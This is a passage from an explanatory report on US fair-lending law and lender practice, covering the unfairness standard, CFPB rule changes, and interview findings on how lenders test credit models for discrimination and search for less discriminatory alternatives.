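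Consumer protection law offers another route. Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, though seven exempt most lenders. Gillis and colleagues explain that under the federal version, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission first applied this standard to discrimination in its case against the car dealer Passport. The CFPB tried to change its examination manual to treat discrimination as unfair under the same standard, but a court struck down the change in 2023 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

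The unfairness test uses different criteria from the three-step test. A woman with a thin file can't quickly build a longer credit history, so she has a good argument that she couldn't avoid the harm. A lender could answer that its model expands credit or lowers prices for other people, and a court would have to weigh those benefits against her loss. Gillis and colleagues point out that regulators haven't explained how to weigh benefits against harm when an algorithm is involved.

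### How US lenders test their models

Lenders rarely publish how they check for discrimination, and supervision by regulators is confidential, so the interviews by Black and colleagues are unusually informative. The 35 participants were engineers, lawyers, outside consultants and regulators from dozens of organisations. None came from a small lender or a state regulator, so they don't represent the whole industry. People who agreed to talk may also have described their work favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB adopted its rule.

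Every participant at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams usually start by rating each model's risk. Models that approve loans or set prices get the closest review, and models further from the customer get less.

Reviewers then look for protected attributes among the variables, ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and measure how closely it correlates with a protected attribute. Many lenders sort variables into a red list of those that are banned, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear and defensible link to credit. This catches obvious proxies but can miss several weak ones that together predict a protected attribute.

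Teams also test the outcomes of high-risk models. They compare groups' approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, compare groups' averages using the standardized mean difference, or estimate how much group membership changes the result. Lenders set their own thresholds for concern because regulators never issued any. One engineer said that teams mostly tested credit models only for race and sex, although the law covers more attributes, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

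One lender instead compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and rated the model low-risk if they matched. This calibration check would catch a model that overestimates women's risk, but not the effects of thin files or false labels. Another lender often ran no statistical tests on models built from ordinary credit data, partly because its lawyers weren't sure what they would change if they found a gap.

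#### Why most teams drop one variable at a time

When a model shows a gap, most teams look for a less discriminatory algorithm by removing each column in turn, retraining the model and measuring the gap again. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different columns and settings and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

A simple scorecard with 15 columns has 15 versions with one column missing, but more than 32,000 possible combinations of columns, even if no other setting changes. Retraining without a column can also shift its weight to similar columns. One engineer called dropping one column "an old school method" that no longer works, and most participants thought complex models needed something better.

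Lenders keep using the older procedure mainly for legal reasons. Many believe that using data on race or sex anywhere in model development could count as disparate treatment, even if the aim is to reduce a gap and the finished model never receives the attribute. Black and colleagues think this is wrong, but regulators haven't clearly approved the newer methods. A compliance team may also fear that improving its procedure would amount to admitting the old one was inadequate.

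The lenders with larger searches train the candidate models without the protected attribute and use it only to measure the gap in each finished model. One lender's lawyers accepted this even when the measurements guided the next round of the search. Another lender used adversarial training, which an engineer described as far more effective than dropping columns.

The other obstacle is lenders' reluctance to give up accuracy. A lender's business side, not its fair-lending team, usually decides whether to adopt a fairer model and how much accuracy to give up for it. Several lenders accept no loss. One consultant described modellers who would reject an alternative with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.49 because the original had 0.50. Yet the same lenders may let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it. If they can tolerate that loss from ageing data, it is hard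 to argue that a smaller one is unacceptable when it would close a gap between groups. Very small differences in accuracy are also a poor reason for choosing between models because, as in the car loan data, models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in who gets a loan.

#### Why model builders can't see the data

At many lenders, one group builds the models and a separate group checks them for discrimination. Only the checkers can see applicants' race or sex, or estimates of them. This separation is meant to prevent the builders from putting a protected attribute into a model, and to let the lender prove they didn't.

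The builders often can't see the test results either. One engineer said that after a bad result, the builders would hear only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. The two groups then pass versions back and forth. This was workable when a model had a dozen columns, but it takes much longer with a complex one. Another engineer gave the arrangement as one reason for leaving a job.

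Some lenders have loosened the separation. In one version, a team tests its best-performing model for gaps only after finishing it. Another lender gives builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it. With 150 attempts, a builder could keep adjusting columns in response to the estimates until the model had, in effect, learned the groups.

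The CFPB worries that disparate impact pushes lenders to consider race and sex, but fear of disparate treatment led most lenders in the interviews to keep such data away from the people building the models. The worry fits better for the few lenders that run large searches, because they choose between models partly by their effects on each group, though no applicant's own race or sex enters the decision.

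#### Examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Participants said that regulators' examinations drove their work more than the risk of being sued. Examiners visit lenders routinely and ask for evidence of testing, even when no one has complained. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," said one lawyer, who explained that the lender documented its searches for fairer models mainly to avoid a difficult exam.

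A lawsuit usually requires someone to suspect discrimination first. When a model rejects a woman, she sees only her own result, not how it scored similar men, and she can't find out whether a fairer model was available. Employment law depends largely on such complaints, whereas lenders are examined regularly, which Black and colleagues see as the main reason lenders test their models more consistently than companies in other fields.

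Examinations also encouraged paperwork. Before launching a model with a gap, a lender often prepares a memo listing the model's variables, performance and test results, and the reasons for rejecting any alternatives. Some teams used the search for alternatives to find better models, while others wanted mainly to show an examiner that they had searched. Because there were no precise standards, ambitious teams could try new methods and others could do the minimum.

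If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, the federal retreat could reduce testing more than one would expect from the laws still in force. Before changing the rule, the CFPB had told its staff to stop pursuing cases based only on statistical evidence. One commenter on the rule predicted that banks would keep their compliance programs because states and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. But interview participants said they worried less about lawsuits than about examiners, and one lawyer warned that testing without a legal duty can create risk, because a lender that finds a gap and does nothing has produced evidence against itself.
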